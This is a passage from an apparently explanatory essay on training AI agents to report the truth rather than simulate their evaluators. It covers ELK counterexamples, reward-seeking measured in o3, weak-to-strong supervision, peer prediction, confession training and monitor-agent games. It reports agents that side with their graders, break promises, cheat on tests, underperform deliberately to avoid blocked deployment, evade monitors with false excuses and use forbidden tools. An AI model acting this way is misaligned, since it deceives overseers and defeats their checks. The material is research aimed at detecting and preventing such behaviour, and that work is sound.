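After 100 snippets, both agents have a reward of 100. If the developers kept training either agent on such snippets with GRPO, all the answers in each group would earn 1 and every advantage would be zero, so a thousand more snippets would not turn the simulator into an honest agent. Adding the 101st snippet with the engineer's verdict would reward the simulator and penalise the honest agent.

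The harm depends on how common such snippets are. If one in 101 has a fault that the engineer would miss, the simulator is wrong about 1% of the time, which is hardly the large loss that substantial divergence requires. But if someone designs malicious code to pass review, the simulator could be wrong every time.

The developers could plant a fault themselves and label the snippet "faulty", whatever the engineer thinks. An agent that copied this engineer would then lose reward. Christiano and colleagues consider the same idea for the vault, with one person tampering while another watches. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The tamperer considers weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits 9. The watcher checks 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. If the tamperer labels the scene, a reporter that simulates the watcher gets it wrong.

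But a reporter that simulates a very patient person, who checks all 100 weaknesses, gets it right. This reporter would still miss an attack that relies on a fact about transistors that no person knows. Giving people AI assistants would let them label a wider range of scenes, but a reporter could then simulate a person with assistants. Better labels reduce the number of questions the simulator gets wrong, which helps a good deal in practice, but some will remain as long as the agent knows things that nobody involved in the labelling can find out.

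### What "may" means in the theorem

Theorem 5.2 states that training may produce an evaluation simulator, but not how likely this is. It assumes that the training strategy is *indifferent* between equally capable agents. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it could produce either. If the developers could prove that their algorithm always produces the honest agent, the theorem would not apply to them.

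The argument depends mostly on this assumption. By the same reasoning, training may produce an agent that answers honestly except when a snippet contains the word "aubergine", provided that no training snippet contains it. Nobody expects this, because nothing about training seems likely to lead to such an agent. The evaluation simulator deserves more concern only if there are reasons to think that training could plausibly produce it.

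Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* separates two influences on what an AI learns. Training selects patterns of thought that lead to rewarded behaviour, and some patterns are more likely than others to begin with. When two patterns earn identical rewards, as on the first 100 snippets in the code example, which one the AI learns depends on how likely each was to begin with.

One such influence is how common each pattern was before training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for GRPO. If a behaviour appears in a share π of the answers and has an average advantage Ā, then each batch of training raises its log-weight, the logarithm of its relative frequency, by

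c × π × Ā

where c is a constant that depends on the training recipe. Common behaviours therefore gain more than rare ones with the same advantage. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* calls this kind of effect "rich-get-richer".

Suppose 30% of an agent's answers come from reasoning about the code itself, 10% from reasoning about what the engineer would say, and 60% from careless reasoning. The first two always lead to the right answer and the last never does. With c = 1 and no division by the standard deviation, the average reward is 0.4, so both successful kinds of reasoning have an advantage of 0.6. But in the first batch, reasoning about the code gains 0.18 in log-weight, while reasoning about the engineer gains only 0.06. After six batches, their shares are about 74% and 11%. If their starting shares were swapped, reasoning about the engineer would dominate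 instead.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* found that, across 318 training runs, this approach predicted changes in behaviour better than the behaviours' initial frequency alone. Developers could use the approach to favour honesty by making honest reasoning common before they start rewarding answers. But they would need to measure how common it is, which is difficult because an honest agent and a simulator give the same answers to questions that people can check. Only their reasoning differs, and models do not always write down the reasoning they use.

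Reasoning that never occurs cannot earn a reward. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that developers should therefore pay attention to which motivations a model tries out during training.

### When the simulator is the simpler agent

A common reply to the theorem is that real training tends to find simple solutions, and honesty looks simpler. Christiano and colleagues give the intuition that the human simulator has to model everything a person believes and how that person reasons, while the direct translator needs only something like a dictionary linking each human concept to the place where the predictor represents it. If honesty is simpler, developers could strengthen this tendency by penalising complexity.

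ARC's counterexample is a predictor that becomes very large or very unlike a human mind. The simulator's complexity stays the same because it depends on the person, but the translator becomes more complex as the predictor's concepts grow less like human ones. If the predictor represents a room only as solid bodies, counting the people in it may be easy. If it represents molecules, atoms or physical fields, the translator needs more and more steps to turn those into "three people". At some point, the translator becomes more complex than a model of what a person would say.

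Christiano and colleagues consider other penalties and find a similar case against each:

- **Computation time.** The translator can reuse the predictor's work, while the simulator has to reason through the scene as a person would. But if the human reasoning is fairly easy and the predictor is huge, looking things up in the predictor may take longer.
- **Waiting for the predicted video.** The simulator needs to know what the camera will show, which the predictor works out last. A penalty for using late results should therefore favour the translator. But imagine a robber who fixes the camera so that it will always show a diamond, and who will steal the real one only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is fixed, it is still uncertain whether there will be a theft, but it is already certain that people will see no sign of one. A reporter in a hurry can therefore say "the diamond is safe" before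 anyone knows whether that is true.
- **Working with many predictors.** The simulator only needs to find the video, so it would work with many different predictors. The translator works only with the one it was built for. Developers could penalise reporters that work too widely, but a simulator could check for the expected predictor and give nonsense answers to any other.

They are most hopeful about computation time, because developers might find training questions on which honesty saves a lot of work.

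In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. A proposal could win by handling every counterexample ARC had listed so far. ARC then described further counterexamples to the main types of proposal.

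One prize-winning idea was to penalise sudden changes in the reporter's answers. Suppose a robber hides the theft by raising a screen that shows a film of the diamond. The screen takes one second to go up on the first attempt, half a second on the second, and so on, until on the tenth it goes up between two frames of the camera. Very little about the world changes between the ninth attempt and the tenth, so the translator's answers barely change, but the simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". To apply the penalty, though, developers must decide which worlds are close together, and the natural measure is how similar the predictor's internal states are. If the predictor describes the world in sentences, inserting "not" changes its state only slightly but reverses the meaning, so the translator's answers would be the ones that jump.

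These counterexamples refute the guarantee ARC wanted, since ARC rejects a method if it fails in any conceivable case, however unlikely. They do not show that simulators are simpler than translators in the models developers train. Nobody has measured the complexity of either agent in a large language model. A language model has learnt from human text how people talk about the world, so its concepts may be close enough to human ones for translation to be simple. But the same pretraining has taught it to predict what people would say, which is most of what a human simulator needs.

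### Whether reward becomes a goal

Another objection is that the argument so far treats reward as something an agent wants. Reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to strengthen whatever computations led to a good score. The coin-collecting agent was rewarded for touching coins, but it learned to run to the right and never had any concept of reward. Højmark and colleagues credit Turner (2022) with the point that a model can reliably earn high rewards without representing reward.

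This is correct, but Theorem 5.2 applies even if the agent doesn't want reward or know that it has an evaluator. An agent that has learnt to call code faulty whenever it contains the kinds of fault engineers usually catch would fail on the 101st snippet in the same way as one that deliberately imitates the engineer. Friedl and colleagues use "pursues a goal" to mean only that an agent acts as the goal requires.

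The objection matters more for predicting what the agent will do next. If the developers replace the engineer with somebody who always checks for empty lists, an agent that relies on a fixed set of familiar faults will still miss the empty-list fault. An agent trying to please its evaluator will start reporting it if it learns about the change. Højmark and colleagues call the second agent *reward-seeking*. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its *grader*, the evaluator that scores its outputs, and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards.

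Recent models appear to represent their graders during training. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. Anthropic also steered Claude Fable 5 against its internal representation of the grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, so the model had been using that representation to earn rewards.

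Even so, a model that reasons about its grader may have any of several goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that motivations close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible as reward-seeking itself and carry different risks. A model might want a high score for its own sake, or because models with low scores get retrained. In a comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one of the researchers who examined the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 rejects the view that the model was only seeking reward on the task at hand, and concludes that "we can't tell what it is".

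### Testing whether a model sides with its grader

As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker and an obedient model behave identically. Højmark and colleagues told them apart by changing what the model believed about its grader. They wrote descriptions of a fictional world in which, for example, OpenAI's graders favour one style of code and its users favour another. A language model turned each description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, training manuals and meeting transcripts. The researchers then trained one copy of the model under test on documents about both the graders and the users, and another copy on documents in which the preferences were swapped.

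If the prompt had stated the preferences, the model might have disbelieved them or recognised a test. The experiment used two conflicting preferences because a single one proved misleading. A model that reads only that graders like a certain style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for the users' sake.

The first experiments used choices that make no difference to whether code works, such as single or double quotation marks. If R is the share of programs with double quotation marks, the measure is

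logit R(grader prefers double, users prefer single) − logit R(grader prefers single, users prefer double)

where logit R = ln(R/(1 − R)). A positive value means that the model sides with its grader. To check the method, the researchers trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

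They then applied it to several stages of a training run for o3 that rewarded capabilities and included no safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership, averaged over 14 coding tests, rose during the run. Its preference between two parties changed comparatively little when neither was the grader. The model was therefore becoming more sensitive to its grader in particular, not just to anything it had read in the documents.

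In a further experiment on honesty, the model promised a supervisor that it would be honest, then faced a task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred completing tasks.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
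|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early stage and multiplied them by about 68 at the late stage. When the late model believed the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time. A developer who tested only that condition would have found the late model more honest than the early one.

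The results come from coding tasks in a single training run, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. The researchers could not rule out that some feature of the documents favoured one party. The results also do not show that correct feedback produces reward-seeking, because graders for coding tasks often make mistakes that models learn to exploit. Højmark and colleagues also measured a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Reward-seeking in o3 might therefore have grown because of learnable mistakes, which Theorem 5.1 covers, rather than the ambiguity in Theorem 5.2.

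On 4 December 2026, vigji (2026) reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that the trend did not appear in an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so this does not undermine the result for o3, but it shows that training on automatically checked tasks does not always make a model side with its grader.

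An agent can also learn to seek reward only in situations that look like training. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic (August 2026) trained a version of Claude in the worst training environments they could find. The model cheated enthusiastically on graded tasks. On alignment tests that did not involve hacking or grading, it did no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible, they could get it to do things it otherwise refused. An agent like this might answer ordinary users honestly and change its answers only when it thinks somebody is scoring them.

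### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Developers usually deal with goal misgeneralisation by varying the training situations. Moving the coin around during training would have taught the agent that running to the right is not enough, because the two goals would then require different actions. Varying the situations does not work against an agent that correctly anticipates its grader, because that agent will collect the coin wherever it is.

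*Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. To test this, researchers need to measure what makes some traits spread during training and others not. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several models and training pipelines.

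*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) takes a related approach, using the Price equation to show how a trait can spread even though nobody rewards it. George Price introduced the equation in 1970 to describe natural selection. In the equation's simplest form, the change in a trait's frequency equals the covariance between the trait and success, divided by average success.

Suppose 20% of an agent's answers come from reasoning about the engineer and are right 90% of the time, while the other 80% come from reasoning about the code and are right 65% of the time. The average success rate is 0.70, and the covariance between reasoning about the engineer and being right is 0.18 − 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.04. If training kept only the right answers and taught the agent to imitate them, the share of answers that come from reasoning about the engineer would rise by 0.04/0.70, from 20% to about 26%.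 Every reward is correct, but reasoning about the engineer still spreads because it succeeds more often. It may do so because engineers' habits are easier to learn than the behaviour of code. The equation covers one round of training, so forecasting further ahead also requires predicting how the success rates will change.

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when reward-seeking beats habits that earn reward without the agent thinking about reward. If training is varied enough, reward-seeking can come to dominate in the model, however rare it is at first. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales.

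The formula from the *Beam Model Technical Report* suggests why. While a behaviour is rare and its advantage is constant, the number of batches it needs to become common is about

1 / (c × Ā × starting share)

Suppose c × Ā is 0.1. A habit that helps with only one kind of task, and starts in 1% of answers to it, needs about 1,000 batches of that kind. Working out what the grader rewards helps with every kind of task. If this habit starts in 0.01% of answers, it needs about 100,000 batches, but they can be of any kind.

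| Kinds of task, equally common | Batches until the specialised habits become common | Batches until reward-seeking becomes common |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| 200 | 200,000 | 100,000 |

With 50 kinds of task, the specialised habits become established first and leave reward-seeking with little advantage, but with 200, reward-seeking prevails. The turning point is 100 kinds, which is the ratio of the two starting shares. If reward-seeking started out ten times rarer, training would need ten times as many kinds of task for it to prevail.

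This calculation assumes that whatever the agent learns about its grader on one kind of task carries over fully to the others. According to a comment on *Physics of RL*, whether reward-seeking wins depends on whether it transfers better than the agent can learn the separate skills. If only a tenth of each lesson carried over, reward-seeking would need roughly a million batches, and the specialised habits would win even with 200 kinds of task. Honest reasoning, which means working out what is true and saying it, is also useful on every kind of question with a correct evaluator, so more variety would favour it over specialised habits just as much. Whether honest reasoning or reward-seeking came to dominate would again depend partly on honest reasoning's starting share.

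## Training on questions the developers cannot check

When developers cannot find out the answer to a question, they have to base the reward on something else, such as a weaker evaluator's opinion or other models' answers. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem means that feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee honesty in these cases. A training method may still work much of the time, and how well it works depends on what the reward is based on.

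### Buying the missing answers

Developers can sometimes learn the answer by waiting or by using a better instrument. But a reward for predicting whether a bridge will crack within 20 years would come too late to be useful. Experts could work out the answers to many other questions if somebody paid them.

Suppose a cheap evaluator judges 100,000 training questions, and settling each one takes $50 of an expert's time. Having experts check all of them would cost $5 million. Checking 1,000 would cost $50,000 but cover only 1% of the questions.

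Developers could use a small random sample to look for kinds of error that the evaluator misses. If it misses a certain kind in a share f of the questions, the chance that n random checks include no example is (1 − f)ⁿ, so developers need about 3/f checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

| How common the blind spot is | Checks needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 question in 100 | 300 | $15,000 |
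| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $150,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $1.5 million |

Correcting the agent takes more checks than finding the problem. Egashira and colleagues needed a perfect checker for 10% to 50% of training steps, which would cost $500,000 to $2.5 million here.

A large penalty can make up for rare checks. Take a question on which the evaluator is wrong, so that a false answer earns 1 and a true one earns 0. If experts check a random share s of such questions, and then give 1 for a true answer and −F for a false one, the false answer earns (1 − s) − sF on average and the true one earns s. The true answer earns more when

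F > 1/s − 2

With checks on 10% of questions, F must exceed 8. With checks on 1%, it must exceed 98.

The extra penalty does not work if GRPO divides by the standard deviation, because rewards of 1 and −98 give the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0 in a group that contains only true and false answers. Experts would then have to check more than half of the questions. Without the division, the penalty works on average, but 99 groups out of 100 still push the agent the wrong way.

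Developers could get more out of each check by choosing questions on which the agent and the evaluator disagree. If the two disagree on 5,000 questions, 1,000 checks would cover a fifth of the disagreements. But an agent that simulates the evaluator never disagrees with it, so these checks would miss it. Developers therefore have to choose some questions at random, and the agent must not be able to predict which ones. Even then, the agent might learn to simulate the experts who do the checking, and it would be wrong wherever they would be.

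### Learning from a weaker supervisor

If no expert knows enough, developers can train on labels from an evaluator who is often wrong and hope that the agent does better than its teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by using a small model in place of the human evaluator:

1. They trained a small model, the supervisor, on true answers.
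2. The supervisor labelled new questions, making some mistakes.
3. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels.
4. They trained another copy of the larger model on true answers, to find out how well it could do.

Their measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

(student − supervisor) / (large model trained on true answers − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the model trained on true answers 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and that model. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

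GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Adding a term to the training objective that encouraged confident predictions raised the share to nearly 80%. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Burns and colleagues suggest that the student can already do the task, so the labels only have to bring out that ability.

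These results do not contradict Theorem 5.1, which shows that the best policy under such labels is to copy the supervisor's learnable mistakes. The theorem describes a perfect learner, whereas weak-to-strong training works only while the student has not fitted the labels perfectly. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) warns that too much training makes the student overfit its supervisor.

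A model may also be more likely to copy its supervisor when the supervisor is a person rather than a small model. Burns and colleagues note that their student models may never have learnt the features needed to imitate a weak model's mistakes, whereas future models will probably represent human behaviour very well.

More recent work has recovered much more of the gap, at least on small models. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods for predicting chat preferences, and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine AI research agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, then reached 97% in five days for about $18,000.

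One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, estimates how likely the supervisor is to be wrong about each question, then combines the supervisor's label with the student's prediction from before training. When the researchers tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, it gained only half a point, within the noise. They think the way they asked for the model's initial predictions gave too weak a signal to correct the labels.

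The agents also had help that would be unavailable for a real latent question. They never saw the true labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and learn how much of the gap they had recovered, so the true answers guided their choice of method. The best method carried over to mathematics and code, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. Developers could reasonably choose a method using questions they can check and then apply it to questions they cannot, but they would have to trust that it still works.

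### Learning from easy questions

Instead of accepting bad labels on hard questions, developers can train on good labels for easy ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, tested how far such training carries over. They took six datasets and the results of thousands of models, and estimated the difficulty of each question with a formula from educational testing. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty β, the chance of a right answer is

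1 / (1 + e^(β − θ))

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance. On a question two points harder, it has a 12% chance.

The researchers divided each dataset into ten levels of difficulty, trained models by imitation on one level at a time, and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on neighbouring levels. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, training on the easiest tenth helped with other easy questions, but the benefit faded quickly for the harder half. When the gap in difficulty was large enough, some models did worse than before training. The pattern was similar for seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

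This is less discouraging for honesty than it looks, because Kordi and colleagues measured difficulty for models, while developers are limited by what people find difficult to check. Measures of difficulty for people (school grade, expert ratings and question length) mostly had little correlation with difficulty for models. A question that people cannot check may therefore be easy for the agent, which then only needs to report what it knows. Differences in how researchers measure difficulty may also explain why Hase and colleagues found in 2024 that training on easy questions worked almost as well as training on hard ones.

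An agent trained on easy questions may not learn to be truthful, because the labels also fit many other rules. It may learn whichever rule is most prominent, or *salient*, in its own representations. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested methods that train on easy questions and methods that use no labels. All of them lost accuracy when the data contained a highly salient feature other than truth. In one test, the model was prompted to judge whether online comments were sexually explicit. With nearly every method, the resulting labels matched the comments' toxicity about as well as, or better than, their explicitness.

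The paper suggests that sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user, is more salient to language models than features such as punctuation. What a person would say may be just as salient, and a model that picked up on it would be an evaluation simulator. However, a method without labels cannot find a concept that is not salient to the model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) showed this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no information about this preference, so its choices were no better than random guesses.

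### Rewarding answers that help to predict other answers

*Peer prediction* needs no labels and no evaluator who knows the subject. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, reward a model's answer for helping a third model, the *expert*, to predict what another model answered. The expert can be very weak. If the model being scored answers Aₛ and the other model answers Aₜ, the score is

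ln Pr(Aₜ given Aₛ) − ln Pr(Aₜ)

where both probabilities are the expert's. The researchers average this over all the other models and all the experts.

Suppose two weather reporters, Ann and Bob, have different instruments, and the question is whether the sun was shining. When both are honest, they agree 80% of the time. The expert starts with a probability of 50% that Bob will say "sunny", and raises it to 80% if Ann says "sunny". If Bob then says "sunny", Ann scores ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47. If he says "cloudy", she scores ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92. If Bob is honest and the expert takes Ann at her word, these are her average scores:

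| What Ann says | Average score |
|---|---|
| What she believes | +0.19 |
| "I don't know" every time | 0 |
| "Sunny" every time | −0.22 |
| The opposite of what she believes | −0.64 |

Qiu and colleagues prove that, if everyone shares the same prior expectations, no model gains by being the only one to deviate from honesty, and no other stable arrangement gives a higher reward on average. This still holds approximately when expectations differ, provided the pool of models and experts is large and varied enough.

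But if Ann and Bob both say the opposite of what they believe, they still agree 80% of the time and each still earns 0.19. They might earn more by simulating a person. Suppose both say what an ordinary reader of the weather report would conclude, and so agree 99% of the time. If the expert could not have guessed that conclusion in advance, each earns about 0.46, and more once the expert notices how closely they agree. The proof does not cover this case because it assumes each model can change only its own private answer, not replace it with something both models know.

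For their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Four copies of the original model then answered questions from 85 subjects, with one copy instructed to deceive. The expert, which had only 135 million parameters, saw three earlier questions with both models' answers so that it could learn how the answers related before making its next prediction. The researchers made 120,000 pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, then trained the model they had trained on deceptive answers to prefer the better answer in each pair. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly.

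A weak expert can work because it cannot solve the problem itself and has to rely on the answer it sees, so an honest answer helps it a lot and a deceptive one does a lot of damage. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest version of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model outscored the deceptive version on 80% of questions. With a 3-billion-parameter expert and 7-billion-parameter models, the honest version won only 44% of the time. However, a larger gap in ability did not always help.

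The correlation between models' scores and their accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where the less accurate models tended to score higher.

Three of the four models in the training experiment were honest, which made the task easier. In a separate test with a 7-billion-parameter expert, the scores favoured deception once half of the four models were deceptive. With a much weaker expert, the scores still favoured honesty when two models were deceptive, but were mixed when three were. The deceptive models did not coordinate their lies. Copies of one model trained on the same human feedback would probably share many errors even without coordinating, and peer prediction would reward those errors.

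### Telling the agent how good its evaluator is

Developers often know that an evaluator is unreliable even when they cannot correct its verdicts. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) describe the evaluator's reliability in each training prompt, so that the agent learns how its reward depends on the kind of evaluator. After training, the developers describe a better evaluator than any used in training, hoping that the agent will give the answers such an evaluator would reward.

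In the main experiment, a user proposed an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had to say whether it was right. The reward depended on the evaluator's suggestibility, s:

| User's answer | Reward for saying "correct" | Reward for saying "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1, or s if s is above 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | s | 1 |

During training, s varied from 0.5 to 1.5, and the prompt stated its value. In the final test, the prompt stated a suggestibility of 0%.

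| Training | False agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Without labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| With labels in random order | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| With correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

False agreement and accuracy add up to nearly 100%, so false agreement seems to be measured as a share of all problems. If half of the users' answers were wrong, the untrained model accepted almost all of the wrong ones.

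The average combines two very different outcomes, since six of the nine runs learnt to use the label and the other three never stopped agreeing with the user. If those three stayed near 47%, the other six averaged about 9%. The runs differed only in their random seed, so developers would need some checkable questions to tell which kind of agent they had.

Training without labels changed so little because, under the reward table, s averages 1, so agreeing and disagreeing earn the same on average when the user is wrong. With the label, the agent can learn to disagree when s is below 1. But telling the truth therefore earned the most about half of the time even when the user was wrong, so the final test required behaviour that the reward had already favoured, under a more extreme label. For a truly latent question, no evaluator in training could reliably reward the truth.

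A second experiment came closer to that situation, because all of its training data were biased. Harris and colleagues trained a Llama model on political articles labelled as progressive or conservative, then asked it for unbiased writing. The model was even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% after training without labels. The labels reduced the harm from the biased data but did not remove it, since the original model, before training on these articles, was even-handed 82.0% of the time, although it refused more often.

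The method relies on the agent to work out what a perfect evaluator would reward. An agent that has only met people of varying skill might imagine an extremely skilled person, in which case it would still be simulating an evaluator. The training also teaches the agent to tell suggestible evaluators what they want to hear. This resembles the sensitivity to graders that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3, and it could become a problem if the agent stopped believing the label.

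### Rewarding confessions separately

In *confession training*, the agent first answers as usual and then writes a confession, which is a report on whether its answer did what was asked. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI rewards the two outputs separately. The answer receives the ordinary task reward, while the confession is rewarded only for honesty. Admitting to cheating does not reduce the reward for the answer.

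Suppose the agent has cheated. Let v be the chance that the judge accepts an honest admission, and d the chance that it accepts a false denial. Admitting the cheating earns an expected reward of v and denying it earns d, so the agent does better by admitting it when v is greater than d. If the agent also had to give up a task reward of 1 when it confessed, denial would earn 1 + d, which is never less than v. The agent must therefore keep its task reward when it confesses.

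Barak and colleagues expect v to be high because an agent that cheated on purpose can point to the evidence. In their example, an honest solution to a hard programming task has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, so cheating earns the agent more reward on average. But even if a false denial also has a 50% chance of being believed, the agent can show how the trick works, which is much easier to verify. Bottman and Oblomkov make a similar comparison between a bluff and a proof.

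In one experiment, the agent had to write sentences of a given length for a judge that was bad at counting. It learnt to put "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. During training, the judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers. The same judge also graded the confessions, and their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Accuracy was also high when the agent had followed the instructions, so it was not just confessing to everything.

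Confessions were less reliable when the agent had made an honest mistake than when it had broken the rules deliberately. In tests for deliberate underperformance, the confessions became less complete after training. The agent often admitted submitting wrong answers but left out the reason, which was that a high score would have stopped the developers from deploying it.

Since the judge doesn't need the true answers, developers can use the method in all their reinforcement learning, whereas the self-report experiments described earlier needed specially written conversations. But the judge must still be able to confirm an admission. If the weather reporter says "I told you it was sunny, but I think it was cloudy", the judge may have no evidence to confirm this. Then v may be no higher than d, in which case the agent does best by confessing only to what the judge would recognise as a fault.

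### Paying a monitor to expose false accounts

A second model could look for the evidence instead. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trained an agent and a *monitor* against each other. The evaluator sees only part of what the agent did, while the monitor reads the complete record and either describes a deception or reports that it found none. A third model, the *verifier*, does not change during training and scores the monitor's claim:

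| Monitor's report | Verifier's score |
|---|---|
| Correctly exposes a deception | +c |
| Correctly reports no deception | 0 |
| Anything else | −c |

The monitor's reward is this score. The agent receives its task reward minus λ times the score, where λ sets the size of the penalty, though in practice negative scores count as zero. Suppose cheating raises the agent's task reward from 0.4 to 1, c is 1, and the monitor exposes half of all cheating. The average reward for cheating is then 1 − 0.5λ, which is less than the honest reward of 0.4 if λ is above 1.2.

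The monitor must quote the deceptive behaviour and the evidence, and explain how they are connected, so that its claims are easy to verify. A program checks that the quotations appear in the record, and the verifier decides whether they support the explanation. Without the program, the verifier approved about half of the invalid claims, and the agent used a forbidden tool almost every time.

Li and colleagues tested three tasks. In role-play, the agent had a hidden motive or mistake and a user asked about it. In the search and shopping tasks, it had access to forbidden tools that made the work easier. These are the results for an agent with 8 billion parameters:

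| Training | Deception in role-play | Search: success without forbidden tool | Shopping: success without forbidden tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 33.2% | 0.0% |
| Task reward only | 30.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed monitor that gives only a verdict | 80.1% | 35.1% | 76.6% |
| Fixed monitor that cites evidence | 96.6% | 37.6% | 80.5% |
| Monitor trained with the agent | 7.2% | 47.4% | 85.9% |
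| Smaller monitor trained with the agent | 5.6% | 47.8% | 85.2% |

The fixed monitors did badly in role-play because the agent learnt to evade them. With the verdict monitor, deception first fell and then rose sharply. For example, an agent with a secret commission for recommending expensive brands learnt to say that it recommended them for their quality. A monitor that kept learning could adapt to such excuses, and a version with 3 billion parameters did about as well as one with 8 billion.

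In Li and colleagues' role-play figures, deception fell from 69.0% to 30.9% when the agent was trained for task success alone. This contradicts their claim that such training drove deception to nearly 100% in every task.

They prove that the agent and monitor will both be faithful at equilibrium if the penalty is large enough and the verifier's error is always below c/2. The limit is c/2 because, when the agent has been honest, the scoring table gives 0 for a correct report and −c for a false accusation. An error of less than c/2 in each score cannot make the false accusation score higher.

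Li and colleagues estimate an error of 0.18c for their best verifier. This is below the limit, but it comes from the verifier's average error rate, while the theorem concerns its largest error on any single case. If the verifier always rejected valid claims about one kind of deception, its error on those cases would be 2c, four times the limit. Both models would learn to adapt to this mistake. The monitor would stop reporting that kind of deception, and the agent could use it without a penalty.

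## Testing whether a trained agent reports what it believes

Whichever training method developers use, they still have to find out what kind of agent it produced. An honest agent and an evaluation simulator give identical answers to questions like those used in training, so developers need to test the agent with questions on which the two would disagree and to which somebody knows the right answers.

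### Hiding the truth from the evaluator

Friedl and colleagues draw two versions of their causal diagram, one in which the evaluator observes the fact in question and one in which it does not. Testers can create the second situation on purpose by keeping information from the evaluator that they have themselves. For the weather reporter, a test could go like this:

1. The testers collect reports from days when the wind gauge had jammed at "no wind" while a second station recorded a strong wind. Each report includes an observer's note, such as "gauge jammed, branches moving all day".
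2. They show the evaluator the gauge reading without the note, and keep the days on which it wrongly concludes that there was no wind.
3. They give the agent the full report and ask about the wind in two separate conversations. One prompt says that the evaluator has the second station's readings, and the other says that it has only the gauge.
4. They compare both answers with the second station's record.
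5. They repeat the test on calm days with a jammed gauge, to catch an agent that says "strong" whenever it reads about a fault.

| Agent | Evaluator has the second station's readings | Evaluator has only the jammed gauge |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, understands the note | "strong" | "strong" |
| Simulator that tracks what its evaluator can see | "strong" | "no wind" |
| Honest, overlooks the note | "no wind" | "no wind" |
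| Simulator that always imagines an evaluator with only the gauge | "no wind" | "no wind" |
| Simulator that suspects a test | "strong" | "strong" |

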